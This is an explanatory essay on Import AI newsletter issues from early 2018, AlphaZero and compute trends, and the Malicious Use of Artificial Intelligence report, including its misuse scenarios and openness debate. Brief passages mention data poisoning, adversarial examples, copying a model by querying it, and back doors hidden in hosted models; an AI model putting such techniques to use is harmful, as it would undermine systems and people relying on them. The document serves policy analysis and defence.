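# Import AI from January to March 2018 and the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report

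## Import AI and AI research in January 2018, after AlphaZero

Import AI is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy, written by Jack Clark, a former journalist. On the newsletter's website, Clark lists jobs covering distributed computer systems for the technology site The Register and then neural networks for Bloomberg, followed by positions at OpenAI, where he became policy director, and Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. He was at OpenAI in early 2018. His stated aim for the newsletter is to make a fast-moving technical world "legible" to a large number of people.

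Issues 75 to 87 of Import AI came out between January and March 2018. In February, Clark and 25 co-authors published "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a report on how people might use AI to cause harm. In April, OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of the principles it would follow in pursuing its mission. All three touch on whether AI researchers should keep publishing everything they find when other people can misuse it.

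That winter, *Import AI* consisted mostly of Clark's summaries of new papers, datasets and software. Each item has a headline and a one-line teaser, often a joke, followed by short labelled passages on how the method works, what data it needs and how well it did. From about issue 80, most items also include "Why it matters", where Clark gives his own opinion, and issue 81 adds a "Why it might not matter". "OpenAI Bits & Pieces" carries news from his employer, and the issue ends with "Tech Tales", a short science fiction story with a list of the technologies that inspired it. The tone varies deliberately. Issue 76, for example, has an essay on the failures of technology policy a few lines below a Justin Timberlake video set at a deep learning conference in 2028. Clark was open about the fact that his employer competed in the field he covered, which is relevant to his judgements on rival laboratories.

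### How AlphaZero worked

A few weeks before issue 75, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, by playing against itself. The strongest chess programs of the time worked differently. Stockfish, a champion program, scored positions with features that human experts had chosen and tuned over many years. It searched tens of millions of positions a second with alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot change the choice of move.

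In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced the expert features with a neural network. The network takes a board position and returns $p$, a probability for each possible move, and $v$, an estimate of how the game will end, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. These are only quick guesses. To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which follows many simulated lines of play from the current position. At each step, the search tends to pick moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have so far led to positions with a high $v$. The number of times the search visits each move then gives a new set of probabilities, $\pi$, which is usually a better guide than $p$ because it comes from looking ahead.

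Training closes the loop. A network with random settings plays both sides of a game and picks its moves from $\pi$. At the end the rules supply the result, $z$. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, $\theta$, to make this quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The squared difference penalizes wrong predictions of the result. The logarithm term pulls the network's quick guess towards what the search found, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large. The adjusted network then plays the next games, and its better guesses improve its search. This cycle continues for 700,000 rounds of 4,096 positions each.

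AlphaZero trains without any human games. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go this way, but it exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the game. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero doesn't use it. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game but kept almost all the settings the same.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs (chips that Google designed for neural networks) to generate the games, and 64 second-generation TPUs to train the network on them. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. To play, AlphaZero needed only one machine with four TPUs. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

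AlphaZero then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It played White in 25 of its wins. It also beat the champion shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

### The dispute over the match

Chess specialists soon complained that DeepMind had handicapped Stockfish. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a December 17 blog post by a researcher who builds statistical models of chess skill, collects the complaints. Stockfish got one minute for every move, so it could not save time on an obvious recapture and spend it at a critical moment. It played without its usual book of prepared openings and without endgame tables, which give perfect play once six or fewer pieces remain. Its 64 processor threads shared one gigabyte of memory for storing evaluated positions, which critics thought was too little for deep searches. DeepMind had also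 released only 10 of the 100 games, all AlphaZero wins.

Some of this goes beyond what DeepMind had published. The preprint gives the 64 threads, the gigabyte of memory and the minute per move. A commenter on the post found nothing there about opening books or endgame tables, and thought the small memory was an honest mistake by people who had not asked the right experts. According to the post, even with these handicaps Stockfish drew almost three-quarters of the games, and a 64–36 score amounts to a lead of only about 100 Elo rating points. A player with a 200-point lead should take about 75 percent of the points in a match.

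DeepMind answered in full a year later in the journal *Science*, after what VentureBeat (2018) described as months of revisions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported a new match of 1,000 games in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it did in the computer chess world championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won by a large margin against a January 2018 version of Stockfish and against a Stockfish with a strong opening book. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

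So AlphaZero was the stronger program, and the handicaps do not explain its victory, though they may well have inflated the margin. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 percent in the first match to about 57 percent in the second, which roughly halves its lead in Elo points. Some of that drop may have come from the slower games rather than the fairer conditions, since slower games between strong programs tend to produce more draws. No one could make the hardware truly equal, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and DeepMind had designed AlphaZero around them.

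Other programmers began rebuilding AlphaZero before the paper appeared in *Science*. DeepMind had released neither its code nor the trained network, but the preprint described the method well enough for them to do so. On January 9, 2018, five weeks after the preprint, Gary Linscott announced Leela Chess Zero on a computer chess forum. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it adapts Leela Zero, Gian-Carlo Pascutto's open imitation of AlphaGo Zero, and borrows the code for representing the board and generating moves from Stockfish, the program AlphaZero had beaten. The wiki also lists a second chess version of Leela Zero, a project named chess-alpha-zero, and a Python version for Connect Four that appeared on the same forum on January 29. These programmers had the algorithm but lacked the 5,000 TPUs that DeepMind had used, which limits the Malicious Use report's claim, made a month later,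 that AI capabilities spread quickly.

### Compute as the newsletter's recurring theme

Clark covered AlphaZero once, in two sentences in issue 72 of December 2017. One suggests that AlphaZero may be the crowning achievement of DeepMind's work on Go, and the other gives the number of TPUs, which Clark also put in the issue's title. Issues 71 and 73 contain nothing about AlphaZero, and the name does not appear in issues 75 to 87.

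Compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI system, does recur in those issues. Import AI was already covering it before the AlphaZero announcement. Issue 69 reported that Facebook had trained an image classifier in about an hour on 256 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for training neural networks) and that the Japanese company Preferred Networks had done it in 15 minutes on 1,024. In issue 74 Clark described a study by the Chinese company Baidu, which found that its models' errors fell along a predictable curve as researchers added data and made the models larger. Clark concluded that compute would become "as strategic as data". If more compute reliably improves results, a laboratory can plan its purchases around that.

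In issue 77, Clark explains most clearly why speed matters. Deep learning has little theory for predicting what will work, so researchers have to try things, and in Clark's view their effectiveness is proportional to the number of experiments they can run. His example was a reinforcement learning project by researchers at the company deepsense.ai, Intel and the Polish Academy of Sciences. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a reward, in this case the score in old Atari video games, which are a standard test for such programs. The researchers ran a known algorithm on 64 workers with a total of 768 processor cores, using large batches of 2,048 examples at a time. The system reached competitive scores in about 20 minutes on games such as Breakout, Boxing and Seaquest. The advance was in the engineering needed to keep that many workers usefully busy on one learning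 problem.

DeepMind's IMPALA, in issue 81, took the same idea much further. Many copies of a program, called "actors", play at once and send their observations, actions and rewards to a central "learner", which uses GPUs to compute improvements and sends them back. The learner keeps changing while the actors play, so the experience it receives comes from slightly outdated versions of the program. IMPALA corrects for this lag with a method DeepMind named V-trace. With 500 processors and one GPU, the system handled 250,000 frames of play a second, or about 21 billion a day.

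DeepMind also used IMPALA to train one program on all 57 Atari games at once, whereas earlier programs had usually learned one game each. Its median score was 59.7 percent of human performance. Clark judged this roughly level with simple programs trained on a single game, and far behind the best single-game programs, many of which beat humans easily. He still found the result encouraging, and he told anyone who doubted that compute decides the course of AI research to "read this paper and consider your assumptions".

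The same issue covers a Google comparison of two ways to automate the design of image classifiers, one using reinforcement learning and the other imitating evolution. Each large experiment used 450 GPUs for about seven days. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution reached it sooner. Clark saw AI research splitting into a low-compute and a high-compute branch, with only a few organisations in the second, and said those few might give early warning of dangerous uses. Issue 83 has a small piece of evidence for the split. Yann LeCun, who worked at both Facebook and New York University, said that his students had GPUs at the university, but far fewer than they had as interns at Facebook.

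One issue after the 450-GPU experiments, however, Clark reported on a method from researchers at Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford that did the same kind of automated design in less than a day on a single consumer GPU. The method let candidate networks share what they had learned, so each new one did not have to start from scratch. Clark put the saving at a factor of 1,000, with results almost as good as those of the systems that needed far more computing.

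Issue 85 also covered Atari experiments that used less hardware. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reworked several existing algorithms to use hardware more efficiently, and trained programs to master Atari games in under ten minutes on one NVIDIA DGX-1, a machine with 40 processor cores and eight GPUs. Two months earlier, this had taken twice as long on 768 cores. The comparison is loose because the teams used different algorithms and kinds of chip, and may have had different standards of success. Clark cautioned that the programs still needed millions of frames to reach a level that a person reaches in thousands or tens of thousands. Training took so little time because the machine could play much faster than any human.

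### Policy news in January

Policy took up less of the January issues. In issue 76 Clark summarised a magazine essay in which the security expert Bruce Schneier called for technologists to go into government and proposed a new Department of Technology Policy. Clark was sceptical because he thought it much easier to get existing agencies to deal with AI than to create a new one, especially at a time of political suspicion towards spending on science. The same issue described how Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher and soon the first author of the Malicious Use report, had scored his own forecasts for 2017. His Atari predictions held up well once he allowed for compute. The results were less clear-cut for his predictions on speech recognition, the video game StarCraft and the transfer of skills between tasks, and a couple remained open to interpretation even though he had tried to make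 them specific.

Issue 78 covers the new US National Defense Strategy, which called for military investment in AI, "including rapid application of commercial breakthroughs". Clark saw in it a hint of the "troubling dual use nature" of AI, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. He had gone further in issue 70, where he called AI "omni-use" because a system that learns to recognise one kind of movement in video can, with new data, learn to recognise the movements of soldiers or a sudden act of violence in a crowd.

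Issue 79 reports two pieces of policy news from the World Economic Forum in Davos, a call by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to "demilitarize AI" and the British government's plans for a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It also reports that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, warned there that schools were preparing children to compete with machines at things machines do better.

In the Tech Tales story in issue 78, set in London in 2045, a scavenger squeezes through a ventilation fan into an abandoned data centre to look for old AI chips. Wars have destroyed the most advanced chip factories, and governments, AI companies and billionaires have claimed the best of the remaining chips. "They", whom Clark never identifies, are now talking about registering all chips to detect "illegal AI activity". The proposal makes some sense because inspectors can find and count chips, whereas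 anyone can copy an algorithm from a paper, as Linscott had just done. In the story, talk of a register mostly helps the scavenger by increasing demand for chips from outside official channels. The scavenger prefers not to think about whether the buyers want them for "machines that guard or machines that hunt". Clark lists the cost of building chip factories and "the implicit geopolitics of compute" among the story's inspirations.

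## The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report, February 2018

The Malicious Use report began with a two-day workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", in Oxford in February 2017. Its chairs were Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. On the first day participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then discussed possible attacks and defences in groups. A smaller group met on the second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and achievable. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all attendees and outside experts. The three OpenAI authors, Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, described "almost a year of sustained work" in OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious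 Use of AI*, counted 100 pages, 26 authors and 14 institutions.

Several of the authors later held leading posts. Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic, where Clark took charge of "public benefit" in 2026. Brundage led policy at OpenAI and then founded an institute that campaigns for independent safety audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Allan Dafoe founded the research centre GovAI and became a senior director at Google DeepMind. Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board and became interim head of a Georgetown University think tank in 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*.

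### Scope

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only technologies that already existed, at least as research demonstrations, or that seemed plausible within five years. It focused on machine learning, in which a program improves at a task through experience. In every case it covered, a person or organisation either used AI to undermine someone else's security or tampered with an AI system that someone else relied on.

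The report leaves out accidents, where an AI system does harm that no one intended. It also leaves out indirect effects such as mass unemployment, and dangers that arise between parties who mean no harm, such as competing developers who neglect safety to be first. The authors thought these threats urgent but wanted a separate study of them.

The University of Cambridge's press release for the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gave a looser time frame than the report itself, with co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh speaking of the next five to ten years. The report also includes short fictional scenarios, which the authors did not intend as forecasts. They warned that some might prove technically impossible within five years, and that others might never happen even if they were possible.

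### What makes AI useful to an attacker

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" begins with the properties of AI that matter for security. AI is dual-use, as human intelligence is. A program that finds flaws in software can help the person who repairs them or the person who breaks in. AI systems are often efficient, meaning that a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person. They are also scalable, because adding compute or running more copies of a system lets it do the task more times. Once a company has built a face recognition system, for example, running it on many more cameras costs much less than hiring people to watch them.

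AI can also exceed human ability, as it already had in chess and Go. It can make attackers more anonymous and more psychologically distant from their victims. For example, someone who kills with an autonomous weapon does not have to be at the scene or look at the victim.

The report also predicted that AI methods would spread quickly, since other people reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks, often with the help of published code. It made an exception for hardware, which is harder to get. The rebuilding of AlphaZero fits both parts of this prediction.

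The last property is that AI systems have weaknesses of their own, which nobody then knew how to remove. An attacker can corrupt the data a system learns from, which is called data poisoning. An attacker can also use an adversarial example, an input with small changes that make a system misread it while a human notices nothing wrong.

### Three changes in the threats

The report expects three changes to follow from these properties unless people build adequate defences. First, existing threats would expand. If AI makes an attack cheap and easy to repeat, more people can carry it out, do it more often, and go after victims who were not worth the effort before. Distance may also make people more willing to attack. The report supports this with the example of military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and frequently develop post-traumatic stress.

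Second, new threats appear. Some involve tasks that people cannot do by hand, such as choosing the flight path of every drone in a swarm. Others exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own AI systems. A few altered pixels in the image of a stop sign could make a self-driving car misread it, and if many cars run the same software, one attack could make them all fail at once.

Third, the report predicted that the typical attack would change, becoming more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Much of this depends on a trade-off attackers face between quality and quantity. In ordinary phishing, a criminal sends the same deceptive message to a huge number of people and profits even though very few respond. Spear phishing uses a message tailored to one person, often in the name of a friend or colleague. It works much better, but someone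 has to research the victim and write the message. If AI does that work, attackers can send tailored messages to large numbers of people.

### Digital security

In the digital domain, the main forecast was that attackers with a given level of skill would be able to launch more attacks, on a larger scale and of more kinds. The best evidence was a 2016 experiment by researchers at the security company ZeroFox, whose program wrote tweets tailored to each target's interests and added a link. The report mentions only "a high rate of clicks", but Graham Cluley's *How to spear-phish Twitter users with greater success* quotes the figures. In tests on 90 users, the program succeeded between 30 and 66 percent of the time, while earlier studies had found 5 to 14 percent for mass phishing and 45 percent for large-scale spear phishing by hand. With so few users and such a wide range, the test cannot show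 whether the program was better than a human. The trade-off argument, however, depends on the comparison with mass phishing, and even the program's worst result was more than twice the best figure for that method.

There was demand for such a tool. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages containing malware to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which probably took a lot of work. Meanwhile, 82 percent of decision-makers in a survey covering eight countries reported a lack of cybersecurity skills. In another survey, 62 percent of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months.

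However, the authors knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI, although they noted that investigators would find it hard to tell AI from human work or simple automation. They also mentioned a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs attacked each other while defending themselves. The winning program did badly when it later faced human experts. In early 2018, the forecast about digital attacks therefore rested on laboratory demonstrations and an argument about costs.

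In one scenario illustrating the framework, Jackie manages a security robot in an office building, and her online profile shows that she likes model trains. An AI system uses this to produce an advert for a model train sale. She requests the brochure, and when she opens it, malware written to order by a freelancer steals her password for the robot's controls. The thieves then put the password up for sale.

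Spear phishing is an old threat, and here it expands because the AI system researches the victim. A criminal might never have spent days studying Jackie, but a program can study thousands of people like her. The technique is dual-use, since advertisers routinely match adverts to people's interests. The attack is effective because the bait suits Jackie, finely targeted because she controls the robot, and hard to trace because the people who profile her, write the malware and buy the password need not know each other.

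Other parts of the framework fit the story less well. The manufacturer guarantees that no one can hack the robot, and the attackers fool Jackie rather than exploit a weakness in its AI. A human team could have done everything in the story, and a human still writes the malware, but AI changes the cost of the attack. The consequences may also go beyond her computer, since whoever buys the password will control a machine that moves around the building.

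### Physical security

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecast a growing gap between physical attacks and defences against them in the near term. Drones and the software to run them were getting cheaper and easier to find, while radar, nets and other defences were too expensive for most crowded places, though airports could afford them.

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence includes figures on how fast robots were spreading. Manufacturers supplied 254,000 industrial robots in 2015, up from 121,000 in 2010, along with about 5.4 million robots for personal and domestic use. Owners had registered more than 670,000 drones with the US Federal Aviation Administration. The Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones in attacks, but not autonomous ones. Humans still controlled most robots, so these numbers measure how many machines an attacker might one day use and are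 little evidence about AI. A single company, DJI, had about 70 percent of the consumer drone market, so a government trying to prevent attacks could influence most new drones by setting standards for a few manufacturers. This would be much harder with software.

In the physical scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb mixes with a ministry's own robots of the same brand. It cleans like the others until it recognises the finance minister, then moves towards her and explodes. Investigators trace it to a shop in Potsdam, where someone paid in cash, and get no further. Cussins saw the story as a reason to consider making owners register their robots. A register would help investigators trace the buyer if buyers could not give a false name.

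### Political security

The political domain covers surveillance, persuasion and deception. The report expressed most concern about authoritarian states. Many of these could already collect data on most of their citizens but could not afford to make full use of it, and AI would cut the cost by picking out likely opposition leaders or the few video clips worth human review. In democracies, the report predicted convincing fake recordings and propaganda tailored to the people most likely to believe it. It also noted that good forgeries would let liars dismiss genuine recordings as fakes.

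On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test on which humans score 95 percent, the best systems had gone from about 70 percent accuracy to 98 percent in about five years. This progress made automated surveillance more plausible. The evidence on persuasion was weaker. In an experiment reported in 2014, Facebook altered the news feeds of over half a million users, which changed the emotional content of their posts only modestly. Automated accounts appeared to have tried to sway opinion during the 2016 US election, but the report said it was unclear how effective such accounts are.

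In late 2017, while the authors were writing the report, Reddit users began sharing "deepfakes", pornographic videos in which software had replaced one person's face with another's. Reddit and other sites cracked down on them. The authors thought this had probably slowed the technique's spread at least somewhat, especially among less skilled users, and they used the episode to show how much depends on the large platforms.

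In the political scenario, a man named Avinash is angry about corruption and cyberattacks. He writes long complaints online, then orders materials for a protest sign and some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes for him at work, because a "predictive civil disruption system" has flagged him as a threat. The officer tells him that he can't argue with 99.9 percent accuracy, but a system with that accuracy would be wrong about a thousand people in a city of a million.

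### Recommendations and research areas

The authors made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on malicious uses of AI.
2. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
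4. Many more kinds of people should join the discussion, including civil society groups, businesses, national security experts and the general public.

The first two responded to a worry from the workshop that two problems would reinforce each other. Policymakers who did not understand AI might write bad rules, and researchers might avoid the subject for fear that talk of misuse would damage their field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring premature regulation. If researchers stayed away, policymakers would learn less and write worse rules.

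None of the four recommendations assigns a specific task to a specific body with a deadline. The authors said the work was exploratory and they preferred to list research topics, which they grouped into four priority areas. The first covers lessons from cybersecurity, such as red teaming (attacking your own system to find its flaws), confidential reporting of weaknesses in AI systems, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has certain properties). It also includes secure chips, which might, for example, prevent anyone from copying a trained model unless the original is deleted.

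The second area is openness. The third is a culture of responsibility, which includes ethics teaching, professional standards and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth is technical and legal measures, such as better privacy protection, the shared use of AI for defence and the monitoring of computing hardware. This monitoring resembles the chip register in Clark's January story. The authors compared it with the tracking of nuclear material and asked whether it would encourage countries to race for more compute.

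### Options for openness

Machine learning researchers in 2018 published most of their work openly, often with source code. Brundage and colleagues agreed that this helped researchers build on each other's results and brought new methods into wide use. Open publication also gave attackers better tools, so the authors asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons.

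"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" treated openness as a matter of degree. A laboratory can describe an achievement vaguely, outline the algorithm, or release the code with a trained model and a tutorial. The more it shares, the less skill and compute others need to reproduce the result. Sharing less makes misuse harder, but it also slows research and obstructs legitimate users. DeepMind's AlphaZero preprint fell between these extremes, and volunteers still set about rebuilding the program, so partial disclosure may do little to stop skilled people.

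The authors also saw that a company could abuse the idea by claiming to protect the public when it was really protecting its lead over competitors. Laboratories that withheld results usually wanted to protect their intellectual property. The authors therefore wanted anyone who publishes less to give the reasons publicly, so that others can judge them.

**Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would ask what could happen if a capability became widely available, then decide whether to publish it and in how much detail. Computer security researchers already make similar decisions. They often tell a manufacturer about a flaw and give it time to prepare a fix, and they may publish a demonstration that stops short of a working attack. The report's AI example was software that imitates a specific person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was reportedly about to sell as a service. The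 report described a possible institution that could hold back such work until safeguards were ready while still crediting the researchers for being first.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also raises doubts about assessing research for potential misuse and restricting its publication. Assessment might be premature while few critical systems used AI and no one knew which research mattered most for security. It is unclear whether anyone can reliably predict which capabilities people will abuse. Security researchers need access to dangerous methods to test defences against them. Restricting a few papers might do little harm to the field, but if restriction became common, someone would have to build institutions to balance everyone's interests.

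A provider can offer a model through a central service, keeping it on its own computers and letting customers use it remotely under terms that forbid misuse. Companies already sold image recognition this way. Anyone can benefit from the model without getting the technology behind it. The provider can limit how fast each customer uses the service, take legal action against those who break the terms, and perhaps set a price per use that makes mass spear phishing unprofitable. It can also cut off a customer later, which is not possible once a model has been published.

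Some of the weaknesses of central access are technical. An attacker may be able to copy a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. A provider may be unable to tell malicious uses from innocent ones, and the scheme stops working once other people can build the same system. Honest researchers also lose access to the details. Central access also gives a few organisations a lot of power. They could misuse the systems, employ someone who does, or hide a back door in a model that thousands of customers rely on.

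**Sharing within trusted groups.** Organisations would share the most hazardous work, such as tools for automated hacking, only with others that met agreed standards. Members might have to demonstrate good security and accept random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyberattacks through similar bodies. A group like this would get some of the benefit of open research, because more people could look for problems, and it could publish the work later if they found no danger.

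The report raised fewer objections to this option than to the other two, but also developed it in less detail. It left open how to judge whether a member was trustworthy, which kinds of information to share, how groups could come to trust each other enough to take part, and what the risks were. One obvious risk is that established laboratories could exclude newcomers and give security as the reason.

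The report did not choose between the options, which can overlap. It said governments should avoid placing controls on AI like the export controls they had placed on cryptography, or at least approach them very cautiously. Like cryptography, AI consists largely of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses and can protect people as well as harm them. The report also said limits on code were unlikely to succeed fully on their own, because not everyone would comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. Restrictions were more likely to work against less capable attackers.

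### The balance between attack and defence

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also looked beyond its five-year horizon to a period when AI attacks and defences would both be common, but both sides would still need people. It did not predict which side would have the advantage. That depends on how quickly various technologies develop, what attackers choose to do and how governments and companies respond. Developments unrelated to AI might matter more than any of these. Its only confident prediction was that attempts at malicious use would increase as AI spread through society, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computer networks.

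Defenders can benefit from the same properties of AI as attackers. A spam filter costs little to run for one more user, and it improves as more people use it. The authors expected defence to win where the solution is clear, needs little coordination and suits the interests of those who must pay for it. They were more pessimistic about manipulation, since it is probably harder to protect people from deception than computers from intrusion. Attacks will also continue if victims cannot identify the attackers. The authors thought the result could be a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks that erodes trust, and that any balance between attack and defence would probably be short-lived.

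Much also depends on who gets the defences. In another scenario, large companies and some governments use neural networks to find flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminals use the same methods to build ransomware, which locks people's devices until they pay. Fully updated computers mostly resist it, but older phones and household devices do not, and tens of millions of people have to pay 300 euros each. The countermeasures then disable millions more devices. The authors concluded that small firms, poorer states and individuals would need protection built into the products they already use, and thought it would probably come from regulation, non-profit organisations or the technology giants.

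The report acknowledges many disagreements among its authors but does not list them or say who held which view. The authors expected many of these disagreements to last until real attacks and defences provided more evidence, and argued that people should take precautions in the meantime. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists supported a pause on certain genetic experiments while they worked out how to contain the risks. According to the notes from the Oxford workshop, many participants doubted that formal verification would work for complex AI systems, and some thought that the greatest threat from AI was the concentration of power. The report left that threat out of its scope, even though central access and reliance on the technology giants for protection would both make it worse.

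## What the newsletter said about releasing research that can be misused, February and March 2018

Two weeks before the Malicious Use report came out, Clark asked in issue 80 of Import AI whether Facebook had thought about how other people might use its DensePose research. DensePose is a program that turns flat pictures of people into 3D models of their bodies.

### DensePose and the "information hazard" handbook

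Earlier programs of this kind usually located 10 or 20 joints, such as wrists and elbows, but DensePose maps the body's whole surface using more than 5,000 points. It first finds the parts of a picture that contain a person, then assigns each pixel there to a body part and a position on that part. To train it, annotators marked about 5 million points on 50,000 people in COCO, a standard photo collection, and a second system filled in the areas between the points. On one consumer graphics card, DensePose handled 20 to 26 small images a second, or four to five large ones. Older methods needed minutes of computation, according to Meta Research's *Facebook open sources DensePose* (2018).

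Facebook's DensePose paper discussed graphics and augmented reality, but Clark thought the technology could also be used for surveillance. Someone could run DensePose on footage of a crowd and pass the results to another system that would flag certain combinations of movements as the start of a protest or riot. He hoped the researchers had decided that the benefits outweighed the potential for abuse, but it worried him that the paper never mentioned abuse. He wondered whether Facebook had considered it, and whether the company had an "information hazard" handbook to go through before a release. An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information, such as a method that others can misuse. Clark added that the whole field, "including organizations like OpenAI", needed to get better at dealing with these hazards in public.

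Clark's headline that Facebook had "accidentally" released a surveillance tool went too far, because in February Facebook had only published a paper and promised a dataset. DensePose doesn't identify people or judge what they are doing, so the riot detector would need a second system to do most of the harmful work. But Clark wasn't alone in his worry. Gizmodo pointed out that police would want to sort people in crowds by their movements, and that the body camera maker Axon had been working on similar technology since 2017. Clifford, in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, recommended an IEEE Spectrum article that drew on Clark's warning. The Axon example supports the worry but also weakens it, since a company already building such tools may not have needed Facebook's help.

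Facebook released the code, trained models and data on June 18, four months after Clark first asked about misuse. Its announcement suggested trying on clothes in a photo and learning dance moves, but did not mention misuse. A week later, in issue 100, Clark asked again, more gently, saying it "would be nice" if Facebook discussed the possible abuses. This time he also gave an example of a good use, aid groups studying patterns of conflict from images.

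Clark had been thinking about cameras. IAPP's *Carnegie Mellon researchers view 3D human bodies using Wi-Fi signals* (January 2023) reported that researchers had combined DensePose with ordinary Wi-Fi routers to detect the shapes and movements of people in a room. This was research rather than abuse, but it's hard to see how a handbook written in 2018 would have covered it.

### Early warnings and anime

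In issue 81, Google's 450-GPU experiments led Clark to a more hopeful idea. Organisations with that much compute would come across dangerous uses first, he suggested, and could warn everyone else before the same work became possible "on a laptop in a garage somewhere".

It is plausible that the biggest laboratories see some dangers first, but they may not be able to give much warning. Clark was counting on Moore's Law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so a thousandfold saving takes about 20 years. But the single-GPU method in his next issue made the same saving in one step, through a better algorithm. The idea also requires laboratories to look for dangers and then talk about them, which Facebook had just failed to do. And a detailed warning is an information hazard, because attackers can learn from it what is worth trying.

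Issue 82, which also covered the thousandfold saving, described Danbooru2017, a set of 2.9 million anime images with 77.5 million descriptive tags. Its compilers argued that programs would learn more abstract features from drawings than from photographs, since a drawn leopard may lack the yellow and black texture that gives away a real one. They had classed 8.7 percent of the images, about 250,000, as explicit. Clark expected this to lead to "grubby AI experiments" that would put people off the AI community, and hoped he was wrong. His main concern here was the field's reputation rather than security. The images already came from a public website, so the release added only the tags and the convenience of having everything in one place.

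### The argument in issue 83

Clark (2018) gave the fullest statement of his position in *Import AI #83*, six days after the report came out, and went further than the report had. He promoted the report under the heading "IMPENDING PROBLEM KLAXON", told readers that he was one of the people who had spent a year on it, and invited them to contact him about events he hoped to hold.

Clark argued that people have misused nearly every important technology, giving axes, electricity and the laboratory bench as examples. He thought AI was especially dangerous because it runs on ordinary hardware, consists mostly of open-source software and keeps improving in public view. Publishing everything therefore seemed to him "somewhat acceptable today but probably unacceptable in the future", after a little more progress in chips and algorithms. He also called AI "omni-use", his word for a technology too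 general to have just two kinds of use, and wrote that regulating it to stop bad people doing bad things with it was therefore "(mostly) a non-starter". He wanted the field to explore new governance regimes, community norms and standards for sharing information before "dangerous things start happening".

The history is right but gives his argument little support. Societies punish axe murderers rather than keep information about axes secret, and they make electricity safer with rules for wiring and appliances. The laboratory bench is a better comparison, because biologists have held back from some experiments, as they did around the Asilomar conference of 1975.

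Clark predicted that full openness would become unacceptable, but he gave no date and named no capability that researchers should keep to themselves, so it is difficult to say what would have proved him wrong. Brundage and colleagues were more specific in a passage of the report that Vice quoted. They expected attackers' ability to do harm with digital and robotic systems to increase significantly if wide open access continued for five years. Clark could have made a stronger case from his own coverage of compute. A method that only Google can afford to run does little harm when it first appears, but the paper stays online, and nobody can take it back when the hardware gets cheap. If that is the danger, researchers need to be cautious well before a method is cheap enough to misuse.

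The surrounding issues offer decent evidence that AI is omni-use. Issue 81 describes researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who took networks already trained to classify everyday images and trained them further on footage from 11 drives by ten drivers. The resulting system could identify which of seven areas a driver was looking at, with 92 percent accuracy. Clark called this ease of reuse useful and "potentially dangerous". In issue 84, researchers in Moscow adapted a similar network to spot burned buildings in satellite pictures of California, and got about 80 to 85 percent right after collecting only about 1,000 examples. The same issue covers xView, a collection of one million labelled objects in satellite images, which a US Defense Department unit and its partners released with $100,000 in prizes. Clark expected this kind of analysis to help with disaster relief and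 military planning.

Governments can still regulate a technology that has many uses. Electricity has at least as many uses as AI had in 2018, and governments regulate it heavily. A law can forbid fraud or stalking whatever tools the criminal uses. It can also set rules for a few companies that everyone depends on, such as the drone maker DJI. Clark's point is strongest against attempts to ban or license the technology itself.

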